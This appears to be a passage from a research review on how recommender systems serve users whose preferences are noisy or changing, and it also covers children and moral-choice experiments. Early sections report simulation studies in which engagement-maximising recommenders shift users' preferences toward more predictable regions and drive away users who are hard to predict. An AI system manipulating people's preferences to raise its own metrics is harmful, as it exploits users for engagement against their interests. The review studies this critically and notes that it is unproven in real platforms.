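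Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a toy news recommender. Population-based training raised the recommender's accuracy faster but also made the simulated readers' interests drift faster and further. However, some drift was inevitable, because the readers always became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top. The extra drift appeared only in systems with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training.

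The same simulation suggests that a system can also become more accurate by losing the users who are hard to predict. Readers used the service more if they liked the top article and less if they didn't, and after a few hundred steps the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. A company that looked only at average accuracy would see this as progress. For people with noisy or changing preferences, this may be a more realistic worry than manipulation, because it requires only that badly served people leave.

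Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whom a recommender could engage more easily by shifting their preferences. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle and made choices less random near two points, so users became easier to engage as their preferences moved towards either point. All users started with preferences away from these points. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another maximised it over the whole sequence.

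The long-term recommender drove users towards one region of the circle and got more engagement than the short-term one, 7.49 against 5.71. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' initial preferences, the long-term system got −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. The extra engagement therefore came from users who would have got nothing from those recommendations under their initial preferences. The short-term system moved users in the same direction, but less.

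Adding a penalty for unwanted shifts raised the long-term system's score on the original preferences to 6.21 and cut its engagement to 5.28. But a penalty on every departure from a user's starting preferences would discourage changes like Tom's and could lock users in, as the therapy chatbot did when it kept serving Charlie's initial likes. Carroll and colleagues therefore also compared users' preferences with what they would have become under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for how they would have changed on their own.

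Neither paper shows that this has happened to anybody. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which the system would act on the incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice. Examples of platforms promoting extreme content don't show it either. Extreme content gets clicks today, so a system would promote it even if making users more predictable brought no later benefit. To support Russell's claim, researchers would need to show that a platform gave up clicks now in return for more predictable users later. The gains from changing people may also be too small and slow for a real system to detect among everything else that affects clicks.

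If the incentive exists, I expect it to be strongest for people whose choices are erratic but easy to influence, since a system has the most to gain from making their choices stable. None of the simulations tested this, because they made all their users equally easy to influence or varied this only by user type.

### When clicks follow the impulse

So far the trouble has come from preferences that are noisy or changing. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, with its party guest and bowl of potato chips, shows that a platform can also fail someone whose wants are completely stable, if the impulsive self and the reflective self want different things. Besides p, the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, the model uses three quantities. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self while it is still interested, an equal amount of time away from the platform is worth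 W, and q is the probability after each item that the reflective self wants another. Then

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the part that follows. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items per session on average, and more compulsive content has the following effect:

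| p | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The user quits if p rises above its value in the last row. A platform that raises p while tracking only session length will see sessions steadily lengthen until the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content with the longest sessions always gives the user zero net benefit.

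Sessions of ten items can also be a good sign. If the platform had instead raised q to 0.9 and kept p at 0, ten-item sessions would leave the user with a net benefit of 10. The platform in this model aims to make users happy but mistakes long sessions for happiness.

Engagement is a reasonable guide to what benefits users under some conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if no content is very compulsive and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the most benefit possible. If content becomes more valuable as it becomes more compulsive, some increase in compulsiveness is also good for the user. Users can also spend unwanted time for reasons other than impulse. For example, someone may watch a long series of tutorials because they need an answer that a short one would have given sooner.

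The model treats what the reflective self wants as what the person really wants, which is a moral assumption as well as a simplification. It also assumes that users can judge in advance how much they will benefit from a visit, which is doubtful for anyone who keeps opening an app and regretting it. Its assumption that the platform doesn't adjust its content as it learns about users is false for modern feeds.

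Combining this model with the running average shows a case that no learning rate can fix. Suppose a student decides to stop watching gaming clips at night but keeps watching them. Her considered preference has changed, but her clicks still confirm the old estimate every night. Raising a from 0.05 to 0.2 makes no difference, because her recent behaviour matches her old behaviour. Her catch-up time doesn't begin until she resists the clips or tells the system some other way.

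Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a session how they feel about it. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably too compulsive, and the platform should rely less on engagement. But surveys produce far less data than clicks, so the researchers propose using them mainly to find out what kind of content a platform has. A platform could learn from such surveys that gaming clips leave many people dissatisfied without learning that this particular student has decided to stop.

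## Recommendation records: inconsistent and changing users

Researchers can first check the theory against records of what real people watched, bought and rated. They usually run an offline test, in which they hide part of each person's record, train a system on the rest and score how well it predicts the hidden part. They can then compare scores between groups of users, such as those with erratic records and those with steady ones.

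For Tom, they might hide the last recipe he opened, mix it with 999 recipes he never opened and have the system rank all 1,000. The hit rate is the share of such tests in which the hidden item lands in the top ten. The ranking score NDCG@10 also depends on its exact place:

NDCG@10 = 1 / log₂(rank + 1), or 0 if the item misses the top ten

First place scores 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. A random ranking would average about 0.005. For star ratings, researchers usually report the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

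### People who rate the same film twice

The "magic barrier" is the lowest root-mean-square error any system could reach on a set of ratings. In *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, Said and Bellogín (2018) treat each rating as the person's average rating for that film plus a random error. The barrier is the square root of the average variance of those errors, so it is the noise term from the theory, expressed in stars.

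To estimate the barrier, researchers need people to rate the same thing more than once. In April and May 2011, 306 users of the film site Moviepilot each re-rated at least 20 films, which produced 6,299 pairs of ratings. The researchers halved the difference within each pair, squared the result, averaged the squares and took the square root. With only two ratings per film, this formula gives half the true variance on average, so its estimate of the barrier is about 30% too low. This error doesn't affect comparisons between users.

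The age of the original ratings matters more, because they could have been months or years old. Said and Bellogín count a change of taste as noise, along with moods and social influences. Their barrier therefore combines response noise, fluctuation and lasting change, and can be higher than the true noise floor. A third rating would have helped separate these, as it did in Krosnick and Alwin's election surveys.

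People commonly give the same item different ratings. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated the same film trailers several times. Only 35% rated consistently, about half gave two different ratings, and 15% gave three or more.

### Predicting who is inconsistent

Few sites ask for a second rating, so Said and Bellogín looked for signs of inconsistency in ordinary records. Their measure, rating coherence, takes the standard deviation of a person's ratings within each genre, adds these up and puts a minus sign in front. In their example, two people rate the same films:

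| | Action | Comedy | Horror | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 4, 4, 3 | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | −1.28 |
| Second person | 5, 4, 3 | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | −5.95 |

The version that worked best gives more weight to genres the person has rated more often. Among the Moviepilot users, its rank correlation with the magic barrier was −0.40 when the researchers grouped films by genre and −0.43 when they grouped them by intended audience. People with more coherent ratings tended to repeat them more exactly, but even the stronger correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in ranks. The number of films a person had rated barely correlated with the magic barrier (−0.07).

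Said and Bellogín then ran offline tests on 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site run by researchers. They trained each system on all users and compared its errors for the more coherent half with its errors for the less coherent half. With matrix factorisation, the error was about 0.76 stars for the more coherent half, 0.97 for the less coherent half, and 1.17 for the least coherent tenth. Two methods based on similar users or similar films produced gaps of about the same size.

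Part of this gap comes from how coherence is measured. A person who gives every film three stars is perfectly coherent and very easy to predict. Coherence is low for someone who loves good comedies and hates bad ones, even if they would give every film the same rating again next year. Because their ratings cover a wider range, predictions can also be further off.

In one comparison, of 45,981 users of the business review site Yelp, the more and less coherent halves had practically the same error, though the least coherent tenth still had an error 8.6% above average. These users had posted only five ratings each on average, and the less coherent half had posted 87% of the ratings. A single rating in a category has no spread, so many users probably counted as coherent only because they had rated very little.

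Said and Bellogín suggest training separate models for coherent and incoherent users, but in their own results, separation seems to harm incoherent users more than it helps everyone else. When the least coherent tenth of MovieLens users shared a model with everyone else, the item-based method's error for them was 31% above the overall figure. When they had their own model, it was 70% above. Without them, the other nine-tenths did slightly worse under two of the three methods and only slightly better under the third.

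Developers might also be tempted to neglect unpredictable users because even an ideal system may predict their choices less accurately. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (Xu, Ding and Li, 2026) uses the entropy of a person's record, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate how predictable their next choice is. If the entropy is S, the choice is as uncertain as a random pick from e^S equally likely options, and an ideal system would be right at least one time in e^S. People who chose less popular items or had shorter records were less predictable. Real systems also did worse for people who chose less popular items.

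Xu and colleagues then added different people's data to a model's training set. Data from predictable users improved the model more than the same amount from unpredictable ones. A developer with a limited budget might therefore collect less data on the people hardest to serve. But the researchers scored the model on a fixed group of users with long records. Unpredictable users might have gained more from data about people like themselves.

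### Unusual taste and inconsistent taste

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship Between the Consistency of Users' Ratings and Recommendation Calibration*, asked whether inconsistent users get recommendations that match their tastes less well. They measured genre calibration, which is how closely the mix of recommended genres matches the mix a person has chosen. If p is a genre's share of the person's record and q its share of the recommendations, then

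miscalibration = sum over genres of p × log(p/q)

with a small adjustment to q so that a missing genre doesn't make the result infinite. Suppose 70% of someone's films are action and 30% are adventure. Ten recommendations in the same proportions score 0. Nine action films and one adventure film score about 0.15, and ten action films score about 1.13.

The researchers sorted the same 6,040 MovieLens users into groups by inconsistency and compared the groups' averages. Groups with more inconsistent ratings got less well-calibrated recommendations from all four systems. The correlation was 0.88 to 0.96 for three of them and 0.53 for the fourth. Averaging over groups hides most of the differences between individuals, so the correlation across individual users is probably much weaker.

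But Mansoury and colleagues measured inconsistency as how far a person's ratings were from the average rating other people gave the same films. Somebody who has given every superhero film one star for twenty years would count as highly inconsistent, although their taste has never changed. The result is therefore better evidence about people with unusual tastes than about people with unstable preferences. People with unusual tastes also did badly in Chaney and colleagues' simulation.

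Calibration is also a poor measure of how well a system serves people who have changed. A site that kept recommending mostly brisket to Tom would match his three-year record almost perfectly, while one that adapted to his new tastes within a week would look badly calibrated until his new choices outnumbered the old ones.

### Customers whose purchases shift

Film ratings are weak evidence about people who move from one interest to another. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) studies such changes more directly, using 99,355 Amazon customers' reviews of electronics and clothing. Each customer's drift score combines how much the mix of product categories differed between successive months in which the customer posted reviews, how much their average rating varied, and what share of each month's items was new to them. Bae compared the quarter of customers with the highest scores, the quarter with the lowest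 and the half in between.

Two of the four recommenders Bae tested by group, SASRec and DuoRec, represent each product by an ID number and learn about it only from who buys it and when. The other two, UniSRec and Bae's own model, MEMOIR, also use text about the products.

| NDCG@10 | Low drift | Medium drift | High drift | High compared with low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (identity) | 0.0478 | 0.0565 | 0.0623 | +30% |
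| DuoRec (identity) | 0.0305 | 0.0354 | 0.0397 | +30% |
| UniSRec (text) | 0.0703 | 0.0610 | 0.0612 | −13% |
| MEMOIR (text) | 0.0714 | 0.0578 | 0.0653 | −9% |

The last column is negative for some models and positive for others, so whether a shop serves the same shifting customers worse or better depends on which model it uses. Any claim that these customers are at a disadvantage therefore needs to specify the system.

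The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how good anyone's recommendations are. If a shop replaced SASRec with UniSRec, the score for low-drift customers would rise by 47%. The score for high-drift customers would fall by 2%, though their hit rate would rise by 14%. High-drift customers would then trail instead of lead, mostly because the other group's recommendations improved. Switching to DuoRec would restore their 30% lead but cut their score by more than a third. Someone who cares about equality might still object to the gap under UniSRec, but it would be odd to prefer DuoRec for the sake of high-drift customers.

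It isn't clear why the models differ. Text may help most with steady customers, because the description of a steady customer's next purchase resembles that of the last one. One of Bae's experiments counts somewhat against this explanation. Replacing MEMOIR's text-based product representations with ones that started out random slightly raised its overall score, from 0.0643 to 0.0650. Bae did not repeat that experiment for each drift group and leaves the cause open.

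The data also don't show that these customers changed their minds. For the typical customer, every item in every month was new, but few people buy the same laptop twice. Category change, which runs from 0 for an identical mix of categories to 1 for no overlap, averaged 0.795. A customer can score high just by buying a phone case in May and a coat in June. A shopper who has always liked five categories equally and reviews one item a month would average 0.8, because successive items would fall into different categories four times in five.

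The score could also miss a real change. If Tom bought barbecue equipment every month for three years and then switched to vegetarian cookware for good, his category mix would change sharply only once in 36 months, and he might well end up in the low-drift group. *PEARL* (2026) artificially reversed users' preferences and found that the reversal was most disruptive for the users a system had previously predicted best. People like Tom could therefore have the largest drop in accuracy but still count as stable users in a comparison like Bae's.

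*Federated Continual Recommendation* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also found a disadvantage for people whose preferences shift. The researchers trained recommenders on successive blocks of film and music records. The fifth of users whose preferences shifted most got worse-ranked recommendations than the fifth whose preferences shifted least. The researchers measured shift by how far a person's top-ranked items moved as the model trained on newer data. This measure is partly circular, because a model that predicts someone's preferences poorly may reshuffle that person's list even if the person hasn't changed.

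*Continual Graph Memory for Adaptive Recommendation under Intent Drift* (2026) reports results after two shifts in what shoppers were looking for. Some time after each shift, the hit rate for the top five items was still below its earlier level, by 0.05 in one case and 0.04 in the other. But the records don't link one shopping session to the next, so the shifts may have come from different shoppers arriving rather than from anyone changing their mind.

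### Lists that change when the user has not

People who get inaccurate recommendations may also get erratic ones. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh and colleagues (2022) trained a recommender twice with identical settings, deleting one interaction from the training data the second time, and compared the two sets of recommendations. They used datasets of music listening, visits to places, Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts, the largest with about 1.3 million interactions.

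The recommendation lists changed even though overall accuracy hardly did. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and about 0.5 means unrelated ones, their similarity was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95. Oh and colleagues explain that training rewards a model for ranking the right next item near the top but leaves the order of the other items largely unconstrained. A tiny change early in training can then spread through the whole model.

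The researchers also compared the fifth of users for whom predictions were most accurate with the fifth for whom they were least accurate. For one recommender on the place-visit records, top-ten lists changed more for the least accurate group, whichever method was used to pick the interaction. That group's lists also changed more in a test on the music records with the most disruptive method.

This adds a burden that accuracy scores don't reflect. A user in the bottom fifth may see suggestions change because of something a stranger did, and may find it harder to learn what the system responds to. But the study didn't measure whether these users' own preferences were unstable. Their records could be hard to predict because their tastes are rare or they do many different things.

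### What offline tests leave out

None of these studies identifies people who are in crisis, mentally ill or changing their moral views. At best they show what happens to people whose records follow a certain pattern, which is weak evidence of a change of mind. According to Said and Bellogín, public rating datasets keep only one rating per person and item, so they can't show a person changing their mind about a film. They also say that the dates in some datasets, including MovieLens, are meaningless or artificial.

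The way researchers split a record into training and test data can also hide how long a system takes to catch up when a person changes. Said and Bellogín divided each person's ratings into five parts without regard to date, then predicted each part from the other four. To predict the ratings a person gave just after a change, a system tested this way can use later ratings, which a live system wouldn't have. Bae's test avoids this problem by training on earlier purchases and predicting later ones.

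Even a test that keeps events in order gives a model credit for predicting clicks that the feed caused, as when a feed full of brisket wears down Tom's resolve. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* says that companies judge satisfaction by what people buy from the recommendations, while researchers concentrate on offline accuracy. Neither measure would show that Tom regretted the click.

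Because real changes of mind are hard to find and date, some researchers simulate them. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) splits a dataset into two periods and relabels half the items in the second period, so that the system treats them as new. This is a fair test of how quickly a system relearns, but the simulated change happens to all users at the same time and doesn't reflect any real change in their tastes.

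Other tests check only whether a system stays the same. *Textual User Taste* (2026) reports that written profiles of users' tastes were almost identical after a week, but about 94% of the data behind them was also unchanged. It leaves the question of how the profiles respond to a genuine change in preference for future work.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by searching existing records for people who permanently dropped one category and took up another. They could measure how long recommendations took to catch up after the switch, and compare these people with steady users whose records are equally long. Some switches would reflect a new baby or a new job more than a change of mind.

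Such a test would still leave out people with short records. Bae dropped customers with fewer than five interactions, and Oh and colleagues dropped users with fewer than ten. Someone who opens a new account to escape an old history, or who uses a service only during bad weeks, could easily fall below these limits. Xu and colleagues found that people with short records tend to be harder to predict, so excluding them probably makes the systems look better than they are.

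People who gave up on a service are also missing from the data, and their absence can reverse a result. Suppose a system has a hit rate of 10% for stable users. Among 100 users who change, the rate is 12% for half and 4% for the other half, an average of 8%. If 40 of the users with the 4% rate leave before their records are long enough to include, the average for the remaining 60 is 10.7%. Researchers would then report that the system serves changing users slightly better than stable ones.

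## Recommendation records: children and adolescents

A few public datasets record users' ages, so researchers can check whether recommenders serve young people worse. In recent tests, teenagers got better music recommendations than adults and slightly worse film recommendations. Their book recommendations were about as accurate as adults' but were a looser match for the genres they read. Young listeners' tastes change more over the years, but nobody has yet shown that this makes their recommendations worse.

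### Four years of listening

Researchers often use simulated users because studying real children is difficult and raises ethical problems. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) wanted to know whether such simulations stay realistic as children grow up. Their paper, *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, followed 1,262 users of Last.fm, a site that logs the music people play. The users were aged 12 to 25 in October 2011, and the records run to September 2016.

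They trained two standard recommenders on the first six months of records, then used the next six to fit a model of how each person chooses music. The model scores each genre by how often and how recently the person has listened to it:

score of a genre = sum of t^(−d) over the person's past listens in that genre

Here t is the number of hours since a listen, and d sets how quickly a listen loses weight as it ages. With d = 0.3, a listen from 26 weeks ago counts 38% as much as one from a week ago. With d = 0.8, it counts 7% as much. The researchers tried six values of d for each person and kept the one that best reproduced that person's listening. Each value was the best for at least a tenth of the users, which is consistent with the argument that one learning rate can't suit everybody. However, the average fit differed little between values.

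In the simulation, each listener got ten suggested artists a week and picked one or more, and the recommender then retrained on everyone's picks. This went on for four and a half simulated years, which the researchers could compare with what the real users had played in the same period. To do so, they turned each four weeks of listening into a mix of genres and calculated

similarity = 1 − JSD(p, q)

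The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far two mixes, p and q, are from their average. Identical mixes have a similarity of 1. If the formula uses base-2 logarithms, someone who goes from 70% rock and 30% rap to the reverse scores 0.88, and someone who switches entirely from rock to rap scores 0.

The researchers first compared each person's listening with that person's own first six months. Everyone's real listening moved away from this baseline, and younger users' listening moved further in every year of the study. Most users moved away gradually, but the 13-year-olds did so immediately. Among the simulated listeners, age had no overall effect, though with one of the two recommenders the simulated 13-year-olds moved further than several older groups.

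The researchers then compared real listening with simulated listening. In the first four weeks, 17% of the artists that real 13-year-olds started listening to were Alternative, compared with 21% in the simulation. By the time they were 17, the real share had fallen to 13%, while the simulated share was 22%. The similarity between real and simulated listening fell from 0.68 to 0.58 in a year, and to 0.50 by age 17.

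The simulation drifted away from real listening at about the same rate whatever the users' age, so the study doesn't show that recommenders fall behind teenagers in particular. The recommender also learned only from the simulated picks and could not detect that the real teenagers' tastes had changed. A live service would see their new listening and could adapt. The study therefore shows how far tastes move but doesn't measure how long a recommender would take to catch up.

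There is little evidence about the youngest users. Only 23 users were 12 at the start and 42 were 13, and their self-reported ages could be off by a year. The study also included only people who took up new artists every year, so it leaves out anyone who stopped using the site.

Some of the change may also come from how the researchers counted artists. They recorded each artist once, when the user first listened, so a girl who kept playing her old favourites while trying jazz would appear to have dropped the favourites. The 13-year-olds also started listening to fewer new artists, from 13.9 in the first four weeks to 7.8 in the same four weeks a year later and 6.8 at age 17. A genre mix calculated from seven artists varies more by chance than one from fourteen, so their listening would have looked less consistent even if their tastes had stayed the same.

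Fashion is another possible cause. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) analysed 15 years of listening by more than 40,000 Last.fm users. According to a summary by the University of Primorska, younger people explored a wide range of current hits, while listeners past 40 became more nostalgic and individual. If a teenager always wants chart hits, the mix of genres she listens to will change with the charts. A recommender could serve her well by following the charts, without learning anything new about her.

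### Films, music and books

In *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly, using film ratings from MovieLens, listening histories from Last.fm and reading records from Book-Crossing. For films and books, they counted everyone under 18 as a child and people aged 18 to 49 as the majority group. For music, children were 12 to 16 and the majority group was 17 to 29, because 17-year-olds were too numerous to treat as a minority. Children supplied 2.8% of the film ratings, 2.9% of the reading records and 10.8% of the music plays.

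Children's mix of genres differed from the majority's in all three datasets, but mostly only slightly. The divergence between the average child's mix and the average majority user's was 0.006 for music, 0.013 for films and 0.071 for books. Children's literature accounts for much of the difference in books. Sixteen-year-olds' reading was closer to the majority group's than to 12-year-olds', which casts doubt on whether children are one group.

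The researchers then tested three recommendation methods. The simplest recommends the most popular items to everyone. The second, iALS, is a form of matrix factorisation. The third, RP3β, finds other people who chose the same items as the user and recommends what else those people chose. The table gives ranking scores for lists of 50 items. Scores can be compared within a row but not between films, music and books, because the datasets differ too much.

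| NDCG | Children | Majority group | Older adults | Children, when the system trained on children only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, most popular | 0.129 | 0.174 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| Films, iALS | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.302 | 0.197 |
| Films, RP3β | 0.287 | 0.308 | 0.281 | 0.222 |
| Music, most popular | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Music, iALS | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Music, RP3β | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
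| Books, most popular | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Books, iALS | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Books, RP3β | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.028 |

In music, children got the best recommendations from all three methods. In films, the majority group did, though with RP3β its lead over children could be due to chance. In books, NDCG showed no statistically significant difference between children and the majority group with any method, but children's recommendations matched their usual genres less well. With iALS, miscalibration, which measures this mismatch, was 0.160 for children and 0.115 for the majority group.

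The book scores also leave out most of the children. The test required at least five books per reader and at least five readers per book, but the average child had only 4.5 books on record. About one child in ten met these conditions, compared with one older reader in five. The result therefore describes keen young readers of fairly well-known books.

The last column shows the results when the researchers used only children's data. Both personalised methods did worse in all three domains, though they should have improved if adults' tastes were crowding out children's. With iALS, children's scores fell by 13% in music, 33% in films and 68% in books. The most likely reason is that the systems had too little data left to learn from. The music test still had 1,878 children, but the film test had only 218 and the book test 266. A fairer comparison would have used an equally small sample of people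 of all ages.

*The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, an earlier music study by Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, found more mixed results. RP3β's score for children fell from 0.0146 to 0.0026 when it was trained only on children's data. Under the same change, iALS remained as accurate and matched children's genres better. The score for a list of the most popular songs rose from 0.0061 to 0.0112 for children when the list counted only children's plays. Fewer than half of children's top 50 songs were also in the top 50 for everyone.

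*Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (Schedl and Bauer, 2019) reports a clearer benefit from tailoring a music recommender to separate age groups. Its performance improved for every group up to 18 but got worse for adults. So adult data can improve or worsen recommendations for children, depending on the algorithm and probably on how much data from children there is.

### Accuracy at other ages

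Other studies suggest that recommender systems more often underserve older people. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) found that accuracy declined steadily with age. The study compared age groups of equal size, so group size alone doesn't explain the decline. It was an attempt to reproduce *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018), which had found a significant effect of age in only one of its two datasets.

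A third pattern is that recommendations are most accurate for the age group that uses the service most. *When Preference Is Not Enough* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2026) tested eight algorithms on MovieLens and on MyAnimeList, a site where people log the anime they have watched. Accuracy peaked at ages 25 to 34 for films and 15 to 17 for anime. Recommendations for the youngest anime viewers were slightly less accurate than those for 15- to 17-year-olds.

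Young people don't consistently get the least accurate recommendations, which suggests that changing taste isn't the main cause of inaccuracy. In some datasets accuracy falls with age, which may be partly because older people's answers are noisier, but none of these studies measured response noise.

### Four explanations for an age gap

When young people get worse recommendations, it may be because they are a minority in the data, have little history, or have unusual or changing tastes, among other possible reasons. A service would need a different remedy for each. For example, more data from teenagers might help if they are a minority in the data, but it would do little for a teenager whose record is a year out of date.

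Being in a minority probably matters in some cases. The peaks for films and anime fit this explanation, and *The demographics of cool* found that several algorithms were more accurate for dominant demographic groups. But it can't explain everything, because children and older adults were both minorities in the music data, and one group got the best recommendations while the other got the worst.

Unusual taste explains that contrast better. Children's favourite songs were more popular among all users than the majority group's favourites, while older adults' favourites were less popular. In films and books, children chose less popular items than the majority did. Since recommenders tend to favour popular items, children should get good recommendations in music and worse ones in films, as they did.

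A short history is harder to rule out. Children had rated 123 films each on average, compared with 174 for the majority group, so either a short history or unusual taste could explain their lower scores. The music data separate these explanations somewhat better. Children played more music in a year than adults but fewer different songs (1,244, compared with 1,462 for the majority group and 1,815 for older adults). The recommenders counted each song once, so children had the shortest histories by that measure, but children still got the best recommendations. Neophytou and colleagues found that total use and the popularity of people's choices both strongly predicted accuracy and varied with age.

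These accuracy tests were unlikely to detect changes in taste. Like Said and Bellogín's tests, the film and book tests ignored the order of events. The music test followed that order, but it trained on data from June to August 2009 and tested on data from October, and five months is a short time even for a teenager's taste to change.

No study so far can distinguish between all four explanations. Neophytou and colleagues come closest to separating the first three, because they compared groups of equal size and examined how much people used the service and how popular their choices were. Only the study of 1,262 Last.fm users followed individual change for years, and it didn't test whether people whose tastes changed got worse recommendations from a system with up-to-date records. Bae measured both drift and accuracy for individual shoppers but didn't break the results down by age.

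The Last.fm histories in the three-domain study contain ages and dates, so a better test should be possible. Researchers could match 13-year-olds with 23-year-olds who had played the same number of songs, of similar popularity, and train a recommender on equal numbers from each group. They could predict one month's listening twice, once from data up to the month before and once from data that stopped a year earlier. If the older data reduced accuracy more for the 13-year-olds, changing taste would be the most likely reason. Retraining the system week by week on the missing year would show how long it took to catch up. Researchers could also run the test from *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* on each age group separately.

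### Recommendations that suit a child's age

A recommender can predict a child's choices well and still serve the child badly. In the 2026 study, Ungruh and colleagues also compared each recommendation's audience label with the user's age. Depending on the algorithm, 42–45% of the films and 32–48% of the anime recommended to children were rated R or higher. A typical 16-year-old on the anime site got 11 unsuitable titles in a list of 25.

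The children's own choices explain part of this. Titles rated R or higher made up 38% of the films they had watched and liked, and 31% of the anime that 13-year-olds had watched and liked. But the recommendations often went beyond what children had chosen. With an algorithm based on similar users, R-rated films made up a larger share of children's recommendations than of their past viewing, and the increase was greater for children than for adults.

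The study also identified 174 anime viewers aged 17 or younger who had no such titles on record. The same algorithm recommended at least one to each of them, and on average 26% of their recommendations were R-rated. R-rated titles made up 27% of all viewing on the site, so the system seems to have given these children much the same mix as the average user, despite their own records.

Audience labels are a crude guide to what suits a particular child. A 17-year-old may reasonably want a film that would frighten a 12-year-old, and what suits a child can change from one year to the next even when the child's preferences don't. A 12-year-old who already loves horror films will look like a stable, predictable user for years, and no measure of accuracy or catch-up time will show that the horror recommendations came too early.

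## Repeated-choice experiments on moral preferences

Recommendation records rarely contain the same question twice, but researchers can repeat questions in an experiment. Keswani and colleagues did this with several hundred people in their kidney experiment, then measured how well AI models predicted each person's choices.

### Choosing between two patients

Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They knew eight facts about each patient: number of children, years of life gained from a transplant, years on the waiting list, weekly work hours after the transplant, past drinking, past violent crimes, obesity and the risk of rejecting the organ. Each session contained 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. People could do up to five sessions, which were 45 hours apart on average.

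Six of the cases appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Two of the six looked easy. In one, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, but the other seven facts favoured B. In the two hardest cases, four facts favoured each patient. In one of these, one patient had waited longer and had no violent crimes on record, while the other had twice as many children and more years of life to gain.

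Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. People who stick with a repetitive survey are probably more careful than those who drop out, so the results may understate how inconsistent people are.

The experiment built on an earlier study by Boerstler and others (2024), who asked the same people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks. They found that people were less consistent on the cases that divided participants most. However, they had fewer than 50 participants and, according to Keswani and colleagues, did little to examine what inconsistency means for AI models.

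### How often people reversed themselves

The researchers' first measure, response stability, uses only the repeated cases:

response stability = times a person gave their more frequent answer / times they saw the case

Someone who picks patient A in five of six showings scores 0.83. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on harder cases. Someone who chose by coin toss would depart from their "usual" answer about 34% of the time over six showings, rather than 50%, because one answer usually comes out ahead by chance. On the hardest cases, people were therefore closer to guessing than a comparison of 20% with 50% would imply.

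Ordinary opinions seem steadier than this. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people who answered the same survey questions ten days apart crossed the midpoint of the scale in 8.1% of cases.

Reversals were also more common among people who weighed more facts, and slightly more common among those who took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are therefore more than random noise. The pattern is evidence against careless clicking, but it can occur without anyone's preferences changing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with fixed preferences departs from their usual answer 6% of the time if the two patients' scores are 2.8 apart, and 20% of the time if they are 1.4 apart. Response noise will still lead someone who is torn between two patients to give differing answers, however hard they think.

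The second measure, model stability, looks for changes in how people decide. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical rule that estimated how much weight the person gave each fact. They then applied the rules from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two rules agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.6. Sixty choices give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so a person whose choices vary randomly will get a somewhat different rule each time even if their values stay the same.

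The rules agreed less when the sessions were further apart. This is better evidence of real change, because noise should reduce agreement by the same amount whatever the interval, as in Krosnick and Alwin's analysis of the election surveys. But the correlation between agreement and time was only −0.12, which suggests that most people changed very little over these few days.

The response stability score pools reversals within a session with reversals between sessions. Counting them separately would have distinguished noise from change more directly. When someone reverses an answer within 22 minutes, the cause is almost certainly noise, so any additional reversals between sessions would point to change.

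### Who was hard to predict

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted rule between sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few facts and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Used more facts at first, then also relied more on the most important one |
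| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many facts throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed the most facts and kept shifting the weight between them |

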